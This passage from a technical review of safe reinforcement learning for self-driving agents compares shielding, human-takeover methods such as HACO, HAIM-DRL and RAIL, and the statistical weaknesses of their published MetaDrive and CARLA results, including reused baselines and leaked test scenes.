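An agent that trains behind a perfect shield never crashes, so it may never learn that crashing is bad. Zoon tested this in the CARLA traffic scenario. One version of the algorithm recorded only the action that the shield executed, so the agent learned nothing about its rejected proposals. Another version also stored each rejected action as if it had caused a collision, with a reward of −1. A third added a term to the training loss that penalised high values for actions the shield would reject. Zoon trained five agents with each version.

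| What the agent learned from overrides | Shield during the test | Collisions per km | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Off | 1.1 ± 1.8 | 5.2 ± 3.6 |
| Nothing | On | 0 | 6.5 ± 0.7 |
| Rejected actions count as collisions | Off | 0 | 6.0 ± 0.4 |
| Penalty in the loss | Off | 0 | 7.0 ± 0.2 |

By the end of training, the shield was still rejecting about one in three actions from the agents that learned nothing from overrides. Without the shield, their behaviour varied widely because they had not learned which actions were dangerous. The agents that did learn from overrides drove safely without it, although one run with the loss penalty failed and had to be replaced. They also had fewer collisions than the agent that had trained without a shield and experienced real crashes. Zoon suggests this is because the shield rejects actions more often than an unshielded agent crashes,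 which gives the agent more examples of what to avoid.

A shielded agent can therefore learn to drive safely without the shield, at least on a simple task, if the algorithm gives it feedback on which proposed actions the shield rejected. RAIL penalizes shield use for the same purpose. But the agent may later forget what it learned, as seemed to happen in HIRL's Pong experiments.

Even if the shield stays in place, it matters how much the agent relies on it. Suppose a shield misses one unsafe action in 1,000. If a third of the agent's proposals are unsafe, an unsafe action gets through every 3,000 steps on average, or every 75 minutes with Zoon's step length. If only 1% are unsafe, one gets through about every 42 hours.

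People might also come to rely on a filter. In the Assetto Corsa study, drivers who had used either filter got slower in the last session, when they drove without it, while the unassisted group kept improving. Oh and colleagues suspect that the assisted drivers had learned less about driving, but the differences were not statistically significant.

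## HAIM-DRL and RAIL: traffic disturbance and risk-triggered shields

HACO's agents often stopped and sometimes braked very hard. *HAIM-DRL* keeps HACO's method of learning from takeovers and adds a penalty for slowing the traffic behind the car. RAIL, which Wasif and colleagues presented in January 2026, puts a human supervisor and automatic shields in charge of the same agent. The shields act when a risk score passes a threshold.

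### A cost for slowing the cars behind

HAIM stands for "human as AI mentor", and the researchers compare their method to a driving school. The instructor takes the wheel when the learner does something dangerous, and the driver behind sounds the horn when the learner brakes for no good reason. HAIM-DRL replaces the horn with a prediction from the intelligent driver model. It assumes that five cars are following the agent in a single lane and estimates their speeds over the next ten seconds if the agent keeps its current action throughout.

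If $\bar v_{\text{now}}$ is the followers' average speed and $\bar v_{\text{next}}$ the predicted average, the disturbance cost should be

$$C^{\text{dist}}=1-e^{-(\bar v_{\text{now}}-\bar v_{\text{next}})}.$$

The penalty is then 0.63 for slowing the followers by 1 m/s and 0.95 for slowing them by 3 m/s. The published formula reverses the two speeds, which would give the agent a bonus of 1.72 for slowing them by 1 m/s. The trained agents did brake more gently, so the mistake is probably in the printed formula, not the code.

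The cost is meant to apply only when the agent starts to brake harder than 5 m/s². The car's top speed in these experiments was 40 km/h, and braking at 5 m/s² stops it from that speed in just over two seconds. The prediction keeps the brake on for ten seconds, so it always ends with the car fully stopped and five cars queuing behind it. The cost is therefore close to its maximum of 1 unless the traffic was already crawling. It probably works much like a flat penalty for hard braking, and the car-following model makes little difference at normal speeds.

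A separate critic learns $Q^{\text{dist}}$, the discounted sum of the disturbance costs to come, and the agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s,a)-\alpha\log\pi(a|s)-Q^{int}(s,a)-Q^{\text{dist}}(s,a)\big].$$

The first three terms (the proxy value, the bonus for randomness and the intervention value) come from HACO. The new critic passes the cost of hard braking back to earlier actions, so the agent can learn to slow down sooner when approaching a junction. The proxy value and the two costs each had a weight of one in the experiments. Raising the weight of the last term would give traffic flow more priority.

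### What HAIM-DRL assumes about the supervisor

Like HACO, the method assumes that the person rarely chooses an unsafe action (probability at most $\epsilon$) and rarely fails to block one chosen by the agent (probability at most $\kappa$). From these assumptions, *HAIM-DRL* derives the same limit on training failures, with the same unjustified square. The limit covers safety but not traffic disturbance.

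The researchers also set a practical requirement that the supervisor should fail no more than once. Training still produced about 30 violations per run. If the driver met the requirement, nearly all of them must have happened because a takeover came too late or not at all. The number of missed dangers, $\kappa$, would then matter far more than how well the person drove.

They argue that any supervisor who meets both assumptions would serve equally well, whatever their habits, just as learners pass their test with different instructors. Only one driver supervised the experiments, so this is untested. They leave learning from a range of imperfect drivers to future work.

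### Smoother driving, about as safe as before

HAIM-DRL trained in MetaDrive for 30,000 steps, or about 65 minutes. The person drove for 7,759 of those steps, which was 7% less human driving than in the rerun of HACO. After 20,000 steps the takeover rate had fallen to about 0.2, compared with 0.3 for HACO. When the agents drove alone on held-out scenes, HAIM-DRL succeeded on 85% of drives with 0.76 violations per drive, and HACO on 83% with 0.78.

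The disturbance cost mainly affects how smoothly the car drives. Removing it left the success rate at 85% and changed violations only from 0.76 to 0.77 per drive, but raised the disturbance rate to 0.035. The similar violation rates are reassuring, because an agent that avoids hard braking might have hit more things.

It is less clear how much smoother the driving became, because *HAIM-DRL* reports two disturbance rates for the same agent, 0.0023 in the main results and 0.023 in the ablation study. HACO's rate was 0.038, so the reduction was either sixteenfold or about 40%. The larger value fits the description of the training curves, which puts HAIM-DRL at about 0.02 and HACO at about 0.04 after 20,000 steps. A 40% reduction is still useful, though the agent would brake too hard in one of every 43 steps.

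The other ablation experiments repeat HACO's, and the results are remarkably close given that each comes from a single run and the drivers differed. For example, both methods had a 39.7% success rate with fewer, longer takeovers. In CARLA, HAIM-DRL reached the destination on 38% of drives with 11.25 violations per drive, compared with 35% and 12.14 for HACO. HAIM-DRL's disturbance rate was only slightly lower, at 0.0121 compared with 0.0137.

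### RAIL's three risk cues

HAIM-DRL relies entirely on the person to prevent accidents in training. Wasif and colleagues wanted a system that also reacts by itself to rare hazards, faulty controls and corrupted sensor readings. Their system, RAIL, computes three risk cues at every step, ten times a second, each from 0 to 1.

**Steering mismatch** compares how sharply the route bends with how sharply the car is turning:

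$$r_{\text{steer}}=\sigma\!\left(\frac{|\kappa_{\text{plan}}-\kappa_{\text{exec}}|}{\kappa_{\max}}\right).$$

Here $\kappa$ is curvature, one divided by the radius of the turn, and $\kappa_{\max}$ is a normalising constant. The curvature of the car's path is its rate of turning divided by its speed. On a bend with a radius of 50 metres, the planned curvature is 0.02 per metre. A car turning at 0.3 radians per second at 10 m/s has a curvature of 0.03 per metre, so the mismatch is 0.01. A large mismatch can mean a steering fault, but a deliberate swerve around a traffic cone would also raise this cue, because the planned curvature comes from the shape of the route.

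Wasif and colleagues call $\sigma$ a logistic function and say that small tracking errors give a cue near zero. But the standard logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-x})$, equals 0.5 when the mismatch is zero. With the weights below, the combined risk score would then be at least 0.15 at every step. The average over whole test drives was 0.15, so the other two cues would have had to stay near zero throughout. The software presumably uses a shifted version of the function, which the paper does not give.

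**Time to collision** depends on the distance $d$ to the most threatening object on the car's path and the speed $v$ at which the gap is closing:

$$r_{\text{TTC}}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{d}{\tau v}\right).$$

The fraction $d/v$ is the time left before impact at the current closing speed, and $\tau$ sets how quickly the cue rises as that time runs out. The paper gives no value for $\tau$. If it were 3 seconds, an object 20 metres away and closing at 10 m/s would give a cue of 0.51. At 5 metres and the same speed, the cue would be 0.85.

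**Unusual sensor readings** are the third cue. RAIL uses the Mahalanobis distance to compare the 72 distance readings with their average in undisturbed driving. This measure scales deviations by their normal variation and accounts for which beams usually change together. If one beam averages 30 metres with a standard deviation of 10, a reading of 4 metres is 2.6 standard deviations away. The cue measures how unfamiliar the readings are, which is only loosely related to danger. It could score a rare but harmless road layout higher than a stationary car ahead in ordinary traffic.

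### One score and a threshold

RAIL combines the cues in what Wasif and colleagues call the Intrusion Risk Score:

$$R=1-(1-0.3\,r_{\text{steer}})(1-0.4\,r_{\text{TTC}})(1-0.3\,r_{\text{sensor}}).$$

They describe the weights as learned, but the experiments used these fixed values. Suppose a collision is close and nothing else is wrong, so that the cues are 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1. Then

$$R=1-0.97\times0.64\times0.97\approx0.40.$$

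This score is above the 0.3 threshold, so a shield acts. If the time-to-collision cue were also 0.1, the score would be 0.10 and the agent would drive unaided.

The formula is a noisy-OR. If each weighted cue were an independent probability of danger, the score would be the probability that at least one of the dangers is real. Wasif and colleagues argue that one strong anomaly is therefore enough to raise the score, and they give a sudden drop in the time to collision as their example. With these weights, it is also the only cue that can pass the threshold alone:

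| Cue at its maximum of 1, others at 0 | Score | Above 0.3? |
|---|---|---|
| Steering mismatch | 0.30 | No |
| Time to collision | 0.40 | Yes |
| Unusual sensor readings | 0.30 | No |

The steering and sensor cues can each contribute at most 0.3, and a logistic function never quite reaches 1, so neither can trigger a shield without some support from another cue. With the steering cue at 0.9, a time-to-collision cue of just over 0.1 is enough, and other cars will often produce that in traffic. On an empty road there are no other cars, so if the steering failed and no other cue rose, the car could drift towards the edge without any shield responding.

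A noisy-OR can never exceed the plain sum, so the RAIL paper is wrong to say that this formula avoids the underestimation of risk that comes with adding up the cues. In the example, the weighted cues add up to 0.42, slightly more than the score of 0.40. With all three cues at 1, the score is only 0.71, so the threshold of 0.3 is nearly halfway up the range that RAIL can reach.

The time-to-collision cue alone crosses the threshold when it exceeds 0.75, which happens when the time to impact falls below $0.29\,\tau$. RAIL's car can brake at no more than 4 m/s², so it needs at least 12.5 metres to stop from 10 m/s. The cue would cross the threshold that far from a stationary object only if $\tau$ were at least 4.3 seconds. With a $\tau$ of 3 seconds, the shield would first act at 8.6 metres, too late to prevent the crash by braking.

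RAIL also smooths the score over time before using it to set the shield's strength, which prevents jerky switching but adds delay. If each new score counted for 20% of the running average, a jump in the score from 0.1 to 0.4 would take five steps, or half a second, to bring the average above 0.3. A car moving at 10 m/s would travel five metres in that time.

### Choosing a shield

Once the score passes the threshold, RAIL picks from a small set of shields. The examples in the paper are a steering guard, a shield that adds braking and a speed cap. A contextual bandit makes the choice. This is a simple learning program that tries options, observes which ones turn out well, and takes the current situation into account. Here the situation is the list of three cues, $c$. Each shield $k$ has its own set of weights $\theta_k$ and gets the score $\theta_k\cdot c$, and the bandit selects it with probability

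$$p(k)=\frac{e^{\theta_k\cdot c}}{\sum_j e^{\theta_j\cdot c}}.$$

Suppose a collision is close and the scores are 2.7 for braking, 1.1 for the speed cap and 0.3 for the steering guard. The bandit then has a 77% chance of braking, a 16% chance of capping the speed and a 7% chance of guarding the steering. Choosing at random lets it learn how well each shield works, but in an emergency even a 7% chance of choosing the wrong shield is high. Wasif and colleagues reduce the randomness as training goes on.

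The bandit's feedback is 1 if the person does not take over within a set time and 0 if they do, minus a small penalty for how much the shield changed the agent's action. The update moves the chosen shield's weights towards $c$ in proportion to the feedback. This has two weaknesses. A shield gets credit whenever the person does not react, even if they overlooked the danger. And since most moments pass without a takeover, the feedback is usually positive, so almost any shield the bandit tries becomes more likely to be chosen again. A shield picked often at the start could therefore keep being chosen over a better one.

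### Blending the actions

RAIL's shields do not replace the agent's action outright. The car executes a mixture of the agent's action $a$ and the shield's version $\tilde a$:

$$u=(1-\alpha)\,a+\alpha\,\tilde a.$$

The shield's authority $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and grows with the risk. Suppose the agent chooses 0.5 and the shield chooses −1, on a scale from −1 (full braking) to 1 (full acceleration). With $\alpha=0.4$ the car executes −0.1 and brakes lightly. With $\alpha=0.8$ it executes −0.7. Wasif and colleagues do not give the rule that turns the risk score into $\alpha$, so readers cannot calculate how hard the car would brake at a score of 0.40.

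Blending works well for braking, where a value between two sensible ones is usually sensible too. But if the agent steers left around an obstacle and the shield steers right, an even mixture sends the car straight into it. The filter that Oh and colleagues tested in Assetto Corsa also mixes two actions, but it estimates the safety of each mixture before executing it. RAIL has no such check, so the last protection against a bad blend in training is the person, who can override the result at any time.

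### Learning from risky moments

RAIL trains its agent with soft actor-critic and, unlike HACO, PVP and HAIM-DRL, uses a reward. The reward penalises safety violations, takeovers and use of the shields. Another term favours low risk scores, so the agent gets a signal from near misses as well as crashes. The paper does not give the reward formula or the size of the penalties. It also describes no term that makes the agent imitate the person's driving, so a takeover seems to teach the agent mainly through the penalty and the executed steps in the replay buffer.

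Those steps store the blended action that the car executed, with the agent's proposal and the shield's version kept as notes. The critic therefore credits each outcome to the action that caused it, as Koenighofer and colleagues recommend for shields that filter actions after the agent proposes them. How often the agent revisits a step depends on the error in the critic's prediction, the risk score, and whether a person had taken over. Suppose the priority is the sum of these, with a takeover counting as 1. An uneventful step with an error of 0.1 and a risk of 0.1 has a priority of 0.2. A near miss with the same error and a risk of 0.5 has a priority of 0.6, or 1.6 if a person also took over. The agent would then see the takeover step eight times as often as the uneventful one.

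RAIL partly offsets this by giving frequently drawn steps a smaller weight in each update. A full correction would make the average update the same as with uniform sampling, so favouring risky steps would change little about what the agent learns. The effect depends on the strength of the correction, which Wasif and colleagues also do not report. They did not test RAIL with an ordinary replay scheme.

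### Results in MetaDrive and CARLA

In MetaDrive, RAIL trained for 30,000 steps. Wasif and colleagues list it beside twelve earlier methods, and these are the four with the highest success rates:

| Method | Steps | Training violations | Test return | Test violations per drive | Disturbance rate | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAIL | 30,000 | 29.07 | 360.65 | 0.75 | 0.0027 | 85% |
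| HAIM-DRL | 30,000 | 29.84 | 354.34 | 0.76 | 0.0023 | 85% |
| HACO | 30,000 | 30.05 | 350.01 | 0.78 | 0.038 | 83% |
| SAC with a fixed penalty | 1,000,000 | 2,780 | 384.56 | 0.87 | 0.015 | 83% |
| SAC with a Lagrangian multiplier | 1,000,000 | 1,980 | 352.46 | 0.78 | 0.019 | 71% |

RAIL has the best training and test safety in the table, but it had only 0.77 fewer training violations than HAIM-DRL, and the standard deviation across RAIL's own runs was about 11. The three takeover methods are practically equal in safety and success. Adding shields to a human supervisor did not noticeably reduce accidents in training, which is surprising if the shields catch dangers that a person misses.

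The disturbance rates are not comparable either. HAIM-DRL counts braking harder than 5 m/s² as a disturbance, but RAIL's car cannot command braking above 4 m/s². Unless RAIL used a different threshold, this cap would almost guarantee its low rate.

RAIL's success and violation figures are also hard to reconcile with the rule that a drive ends at the first collision. If 85% of drives succeeded, at most 15% ended in a collision or off the road, which accounts for at most 0.15 violations per drive. The other 0.60 would have to be lane departures in which the car stayed on the road. The numbers would be easier to explain if drives continued after collisions, as they do in MetaDrive's standard safety environment.

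In CARLA, RAIL trained for 8,000 steps and then had the highest success rate and return, but not the best safety:

| Method | Training steps | Test violations per drive | Test return | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAIL | 8,000 | 12.38 | 1,609.70 | 41% |
| HAIM-DRL | 8,000 | 11.25 | 1,590.85 | 38% |
| HACO | 8,000 | 12.14 | 1,578.43 | 35% |
| PPO | 500,000 | 80.84 | 1,591.00 | 35% |

In the CARLA test, RAIL averaged more violations than either of the other takeover methods. Wasif and colleagues discuss its return and success rate but report its violations only in the table. Because RAIL is designed around risk, its average number of violations is the most important figure in this test, and it gives no evidence that the shields made the car safer there.

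### Removing parts of RAIL

Wasif and colleagues also removed or simplified one part of RAIL at a time:

| Version | Success rate | Test violations per drive | Disturbance rate | Average speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 85% | 0.75 | 0.0027 | 22.8 |
| Without the steering cue | 78% | 0.80 | 0.0140 | 22.7 |
| Without the time-to-collision cue | 67% | 1.02 | 0.0220 | 22.5 |
| Without the sensor cue | 83% | 0.77 | 0.0049 | 23.3 |
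| Fixed shields instead of the bandit | 79% | 1.10 | 0.0180 | 19.7 |
| Equal weights for the cues | 81% | 0.79 | 0.0056 | 20.4 |
| Without the penalty for shield use | 74% | 0.72 | 0.0044 | 16.6 |

The time-to-collision cue matters most, as the weights suggest. If the other weights stay at 0.3 when this cue is removed, a shield can act only if the steering and sensor cues are both fairly high, for example both above 0.54. That should be rare in ordinary driving, so this version is probably close to RAIL without shields. The shields may therefore raise the success rate by up to 18 percentage points, although the agent in this version also trained without them.

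With equal weights of one third, by contrast, any cue can pass the threshold alone once it exceeds 0.9. The car drove more slowly under this setting and succeeded slightly less often, which is consistent with shields acting on anomalies that posed no danger. Letting every cue act alone would close the gap on the empty road, but apparently make normal driving somewhat worse.

The bandit seems useful, since fixed shields led to the most violations of any version. The sensor cue made almost no difference, which is unsurprising because the held-out scenes come from the same generator as the training scenes and contain few unusual readings. These figures have no standard deviations, so differences of two or three points may be due to chance.

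### Driving under interference

RAIL's advantage is clearest when there is interference. Wasif and colleagues tested four methods with interference in the control signals and, separately, in the distance readings. They recorded the success rate, the share of drives in which a human took over, and the share that ended in a collision or off the road.

| Method | Controls: success | Controls: takeover | Controls: crash or off road | Sensors: success | Sensors: takeover | Sensors: crash or off road |
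|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAIL | 68% | 37% | 34% | 80% | 3% | 11% |
| HAIM-DRL | 62% | 74% | 65% | 77% | 17% | 20% |
| HACO | 58% | 90% | 75% | 74% | 24% | 29% |
| PPO | 23% | 85% | 62% | 49% | 21% | 23% |

With interference in the controls, RAIL needed half as many takeovers as HAIM-DRL and had about half as many failed drives. With interference in the sensor readings, RAIL almost never needed a takeover. Its success rate improved less, by six points over HAIM-DRL with control interference and three with sensor interference.

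Some of these percentages contradict each other. A successful drive by definition has no collision and stays on the road, so the success and failure shares should add up to at most 100%. In the first test, they add up to 133% for HACO and 127% for HAIM-DRL. The two shares may refer to different sets of drives, but Wasif and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. The three methods that learn from takeovers rank in the same order on both measures, which makes their ranking more credible than the individual figures.

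RAIL was also the only one of the four systems compared that had shields, and two of its cues were designed for these kinds of interference. Giving HACO's agent the same shields would show whether RAIL's way of learning contributes anything. The researchers did not repeat the removal experiments under interference, where the steering and sensor cues ought to matter most.

### Missing details

RAIL has no formal guarantee, not even limited bounds like those of EGPO, HACO and HAIM-DRL. A formal shield allows an action only if the car can still stay safe afterwards, whereas RAIL's shields make adjustments that usually help. Wasif and colleagues list formal safety limits for the shields as future work.

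Wasif and colleagues say almost nothing about the people who supervised the agents. They do not report how many there were, how experienced they were, what controls they used or when they were told to take over. They also omit the number of steps in which a person drove, which Li and colleagues gave for HACO. A graph shows takeovers falling faster with RAIL than with HACO and HAIM-DRL, and Wasif and colleagues present this as less work for the operator. But the person sees the car after the shield has corrected it, so takeovers could become rarer because the shields are working, even if the agent has learned no more.

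Wasif and colleagues state that all methods used the same observations, control limits, random seeds and training budget as RAIL. Yet the average scores of all the earlier methods in their main MetaDrive table, and the CARLA scores, are identical to those in *HAIM-DRL*. They include scores for methods trained for a million steps and for takeover methods that the HAIM-DRL team ran only once. The scores almost certainly come from the older experiments, where the agents had 240 distance beams instead of 72. This would also explain how some agents averaged more than four violations per drive in a test that supposedly ends at the first collision.

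HAIM-DRL's agent drove alone in its tests. Wasif and colleagues never clearly state that RAIL's agent did. Its shields were probably on, so it is unknown how well the agent drives without them.

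## What the published comparisons can and cannot show

Researchers have tested six of the methods covered so far for both success and safety in MetaDrive. The best agent trained with each method reaches the destination on 83% to 91% of test drives, but the experiments differ in many ways.

| Method | Supervisor in training | What the agent learns from | Steps with a person driving | Runs | Who drives in the test | Success rate |
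|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EGPO | Trained policy | Reward and the policy's takeovers | None | 5 | Agent alone | 85% |
| HACO | One person per run, with a steering wheel | Takeovers | 8,316 of 30,000 | 3 | Agent alone | 83% |
| HAIM-DRL | One driver | Takeovers and a penalty for slowing traffic | 7,759 of 30,000 | More than one | Agent alone | 85% |
| PVP | People with a keyboard | Takeovers | 14,600 of 40,000 | More than one | Agent alone | 86% |
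| C-HAC | People with a steering wheel for 50,000 steps, then nobody | Takeovers, then a reward | 15,000 of 1,000,000 | 3 | No person | 91% |
| RAIL | A person and automatic shields | Reward, with penalties for violations, takeovers and shield use | Not reported | 5 | Agent, probably with its shields | 85% |

The last column can't be used to rank the methods, because C-HAC's agent practised for 25 to 33 times as many steps as most of the others, and RAIL's agent probably had help in the test. Comparisons within one team's experiments are more informative, because the team can keep the test the same for every method. It also helps when several teams run the same method, since their scores ought to agree.

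### The same method with different scores

Three sets of experiments overlap enough to check this. Li and colleagues developed HACO and supervised with a steering wheel. Peng and colleagues developed PVP and used a keyboard for their main comparison. Another group, also Li and colleagues, developed C-HAC and used a steering wheel. Each cell in the table gives the success rate, then the training violations.

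| Method | HACO experiments | PVP experiments | C-HAC experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 4%; 38 | 4.5%; 56 | 30%; 56 |
| IWR | 64%; 77 | 46.5%; 52 | 70%; 49 |
| HACO | 83%; 30 | 13.9%; 130 | – |
| PVP | – | 85.7%; 77 | 81%; 36 |
| SAC, no supervisor | 82%; 2,760 | 82%; 2,760 | 74%; 8,860 |
| PPO, no supervisor | 69%; 24,340 | 69%; 24,340 | 44%; 45,120 |

HACO's success rate fell from 83% in the first set of results to 13.9% in the second, and it went from leading IWR by 19 percentage points to trailing it by 33. The standard deviation across HACO's three original runs was only 4 points, so ordinary variation between runs is unlikely to explain the drop. But the 13.9% is reported without a standard deviation, which suggests it comes from a single run, and that run could have gone wrong.

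The control device is a plausible cause. HACO puts no limit on the values it assigns to extreme human actions, which may explain its failure with a gamepad. Keyboard driving may also contain more of these actions than driving with a wheel, because a key is either pressed or not. PVP, which limits its values, did well with all three devices.

Differences in human skill probably explain less. People succeeded in 98% of the recorded human drives in the HACO experiments and 97% in the PVP experiments, although they averaged more violations per drive in the PVP experiments (0.39, compared with 0.16). PVP also learned well from keyboard supervision, and IWR's performance fell far less than HACO's. The way the person supervised could matter more, since HACO's success rate had already dropped to 40% when its developers tried fewer, longer takeovers. In the keyboard run, the person drove for 48% of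 the steps, compared with 28% in the original experiments.

All three of HACO's developers also worked on PVP, so unfamiliarity with the method is not a good explanation either. The comparison used HACO's public code. If it also kept settings chosen for a steering wheel, retuning might recover some of the loss. To separate these causes, the same people would have to supervise HACO several times with each device.

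PVP's training violations differ in the other direction. They averaged 76.8 in the keyboard experiments and 35.7 in the C-HAC experiments. *From Learning to Mastery*, by the same group as C-HAC, gives 33.7. PVP's developers also tested it with a wheel and counted only 12 violations, about a third as many as the later group counted with a similar device. The lower C-HAC figure therefore doesn't show that a wheel halves the number of violations.

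The methods without a supervisor also crashed more, so something besides the device and the person must have changed. SAC had about three times as many violations in the C-HAC experiments as in HACO's, and PPO had nearly twice as many. The C-HAC group trained on 20 scenes instead of 50 and subtracted 5 points from the reward for a collision. Either change could have affected the counts, as could different tuning. Violation counts from different papers therefore aren't comparable, even when they come from MetaDrive's safety test.

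### Rows that appear more than once

Some figures match too closely across papers to look like independent measurements. The HACO and PVP papers and the RAIL comparison by Wasif and colleagues all report the same eight numbers for CPO, the constrained method without a supervisor: 4,360 ± 2,220 training violations, a return of 194.06 ± 108.86, 1.71 ± 1.02 violations per test drive and a success rate of 0.21 ± 0.29. The HACO and RAIL papers also report the same figures for PPO in CARLA (80.84 violations, a return of 1,591.00 and 35% success).

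Repeating the experiment would be very unlikely to produce the same figures. With five runs and a standard deviation of 2,220, two independent averages would typically differ by more than a thousand violations. The chance that both round to 4,360 is about 1 in 350, and the other figures would have to match too. A rerun with the same software and random seeds might reproduce every digit, but it would add no information about how much the result varies.

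Peng and colleagues say they obtained training results for various baselines in MetaDrive from HACO's open-source code. The five rows of their table for SAC, PPO, CPO and the two Lagrangian methods match HACO's. Wasif and colleagues describe the scores in their MetaDrive table as averages over five seeds and do not identify any row as taken from earlier work.

Reusing a published result is legitimate and saves a lot of computation, provided that the test has not changed. However, the CPO result that appears in three papers is only one piece of evidence. Averaging the three tables, or counting three wins over CPO, would count the same five runs three times.

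The two papers from the C-HAC group also overlap. C-HAC's human-guided stage and the method in *From Learning to Mastery* have the same scores and standard deviations in every results column. Most of the baselines match too. An exception is PVP, which has an average return of 338.28 in both papers but 0.90 violations per test drive in one and 0.65 in the other. The group's own method had 0.31, so its lead over PVP is 0.59 or 0.34 violations per drive, depending on the paper.

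The C-HAC table's row for human driving is also inconsistent, as it lists 23 violations for 100 recorded drives, or 0.23 per drive, but gives the average as 0.39. PVP's table gives the same average but lists 39 violations, which would be correct for 100 drives.

### How large a difference has to be

RAIL averaged 29.07 training violations, with a standard deviation of 11.36 across five seeds. The HACO row in the same table has 30.05 ± 10.89. The difference is 0.98, and its standard error, which measures how much such a difference would vary by chance, is

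$$\sqrt{\frac{11.36^2}{5}+\frac{10.89^2}{5}}\approx 7.0.$$

The difference is about a seventh of its standard error. A 95% confidence interval runs from 17 fewer violations for RAIL to 15 more, so the data do not show which method is safer during training. If the HACO row comes from three runs, as in the original experiments, the standard error rises to about 8.

With five runs per method, the difference between methods would have to be about 20 violations, two-thirds of HACO's total, for an experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A true difference of 0.98 violations is too small to matter, and detecting it that reliably would take about 2,000 runs of each method. At 50 minutes a run, that is roughly 1,700 hours of supervision per method.

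Success rates have a second source of error, the limited number of test drives. If an agent drives once through each of 50 held-out scenes and succeeds in 85% of them, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.85\times0.15}{50}}\approx0.05,$$

which gives a 95% interval of about 0.10 on either side, from 0.75 to 0.95. The gap between HACO's 83% and RAIL's 85% amounts to one drive in 50. With the ten test scenes in *From Learning to Mastery*, a single pass would leave an uncertainty of about 23 points either way. More passes with different traffic would narrow these intervals, but drives on the same map are not fully independent.

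Extra test drives also cannot show how the method would perform if it were retrained. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, measured this variation in MetaDrive without a human supervisor. They trained two groups of agents with the same effective configuration and compared how often a drive accumulated a cost above 100. The rates differed by 7 to 8 percentage points at each of three difficulty levels. On the hardest level, they differed by 11.5 points even for the four random seeds that both groups shared.

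Many of the takeover baselines were run only once, so we don't know how much their results would vary between runs. Whether a gap to one of these baselines is convincing depends on that variation. HACO beat IWR by 19 points in its own experiments. That gap would be about four times what chance usually produces if IWR were as consistent as HACO, with a standard deviation of 4 points, but unremarkable if IWR varied as much as SAC, at 18 points. HACO's lead of 79 points over HG-DAgger would be convincing in either case.

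### One person, many runs

Repeating a run with a new random seed measures how much the algorithm varies, but not how much supervisors vary unless different people take part. HAIM-DRL, for example, had only one driver.

If success rates had a standard deviation of 10 points between agents trained by different people, and 4 points between repeated runs with the same person, the average of three runs with one person would have an apparent standard error of 2.3 points. As a prediction of what another person would achieve, that average would be uncertain by more than 10 points. Nobody has measured the variation between trainers for HACO, PVP or RAIL, so the published standard deviations may badly understate the uncertainty.

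People also improve with practice and may try harder for one method than another. The PVP supervisors knew how the test scores were calculated. This is reasonable when the aim is to teach a defined task, but it lets supervisors teach towards the score. If supervisors also know which method is new, their expectations can affect how patiently they supervise it. The Hug-DRL study avoided this by not telling its drivers which method was which.

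A trained policy applies the same rule to every method, which removes most of these problems. The PVP and HACO experiments used only live people, and EGPO's main experiments used only a trained policy. The PPL experiments used both, and the five methods with both results listed earlier ranked in the same order each time: PPL, PVP, ThriftyDAgger, IWR and EIL. The gap between PVP and ThriftyDAgger was only one point with people, though, and may not be real. All five methods scored 4 to 10 points higher with the trained policy.

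This is encouraging for using simulated supervisors to compare algorithms. But a trained policy acting as supervisor reacts at once and reads the simulator's exact measurements, so its results provide little evidence about methods designed to cope with late or careless takeovers. It also cannot show whether a method is tiring to supervise. It would be sensible to use trained policies for the many runs needed to rank algorithms, then check the main result with people.

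### Choosing the best moment to test

Reporting the best score among several versions of an agent, as Peng and colleagues did, usually inflates the result, even if the agent has stopped improving. Suppose researchers test 20 versions on 50 independent drives each, and every version has a true success rate of 80%. The scores would have a standard deviation of 5.7 points, and the highest score would average about 91%.

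The real bias is probably smaller, because successive versions of an agent face the same scenes and tend to fail in the same places. It can still affect a ranking if one method has more versions to choose from. An agent that trains for a million steps may have more chances of a lucky score than one that trains for 40,000. Choosing the best-scoring version could therefore favour the methods without a supervisor in these comparisons.

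RAIL's separate validation split avoids the problem if the final test uses different scenes. Tetteh and Fleming compared the final versions of their agents, which is simpler and requires no choice between versions, but penalises a method whose performance happens to dip at the end of training.

### Held-out scenes that were not held out

A different fault can affect the test itself. *Seeing Before Colliding* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) added signals from CLIP to PPO with a Lagrangian multiplier. CLIP is a model that scores how well an image matches a sentence, in this case including one that describes a car about to crash into a barrier. Tetteh and Fleming intended to test the agents on MetaDrive scenes numbered 10,000 to 10,019, which they had not chosen as training seeds.

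According to this June 2026 paper, MetaDrive by default divides the requested scene number by the size of its pool of scenes and uses the remainder. With a pool of 100, scene 10,000 becomes scene 0 and scene 10,019 becomes scene 19, both of which are in the training set. Before Tetteh and Fleming enlarged the pool to 10,000 scenes, around 40% of drives were very costly, both with and without CLIP. With the larger pool, they reported rates on the medium level of 41% without CLIP and 26% with it.

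But 10,000 divided by 10,000 also leaves a remainder of 0, so the test scenes still came from the training pool, as the same researchers acknowledge in their September paper. The larger pool makes an agent less likely to have practised on a particular scene, but some overlap is still likely. Each drive lasts at most 1,000 steps, so a million training steps contain at least 1,000 drives, and any given scene had at least a 10% chance of appearing. The actual overlap is unknown because the researchers did not record which scenes the agents drove.

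Tetteh and Fleming describe two other problems in their September paper. MetaDrive can place different traffic on the same map at every reset, so two agents with the same scene number may face different cars. A simulator can also retain information between episodes, so a result can depend on earlier drives. They therefore fixed the traffic and started a new simulator for every test drive. When they repeated five drives this way, the returns, costs and lengths were identical.

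The conclusions changed considerably:

| Level | June: without CLIP | June: with CLIP | September: without CLIP | September: with CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30% | 35% | 14.0% | 32.7% |
| Medium | 41% | 26% | 26.0% | 28.0% |
| Hard | 33% | 31% | 31.6% | 19.4% |

These are shares of drives with a cost above 100. The only clear benefit was on the medium level in June and on the hard level in September. The agents, the number of drives and the number of training runs also changed, so the new test procedure may not explain the whole difference. The two papers also differ on the June results for the medium level, which the first attributes to the pool of 10,000 and the second to a pool of 100.

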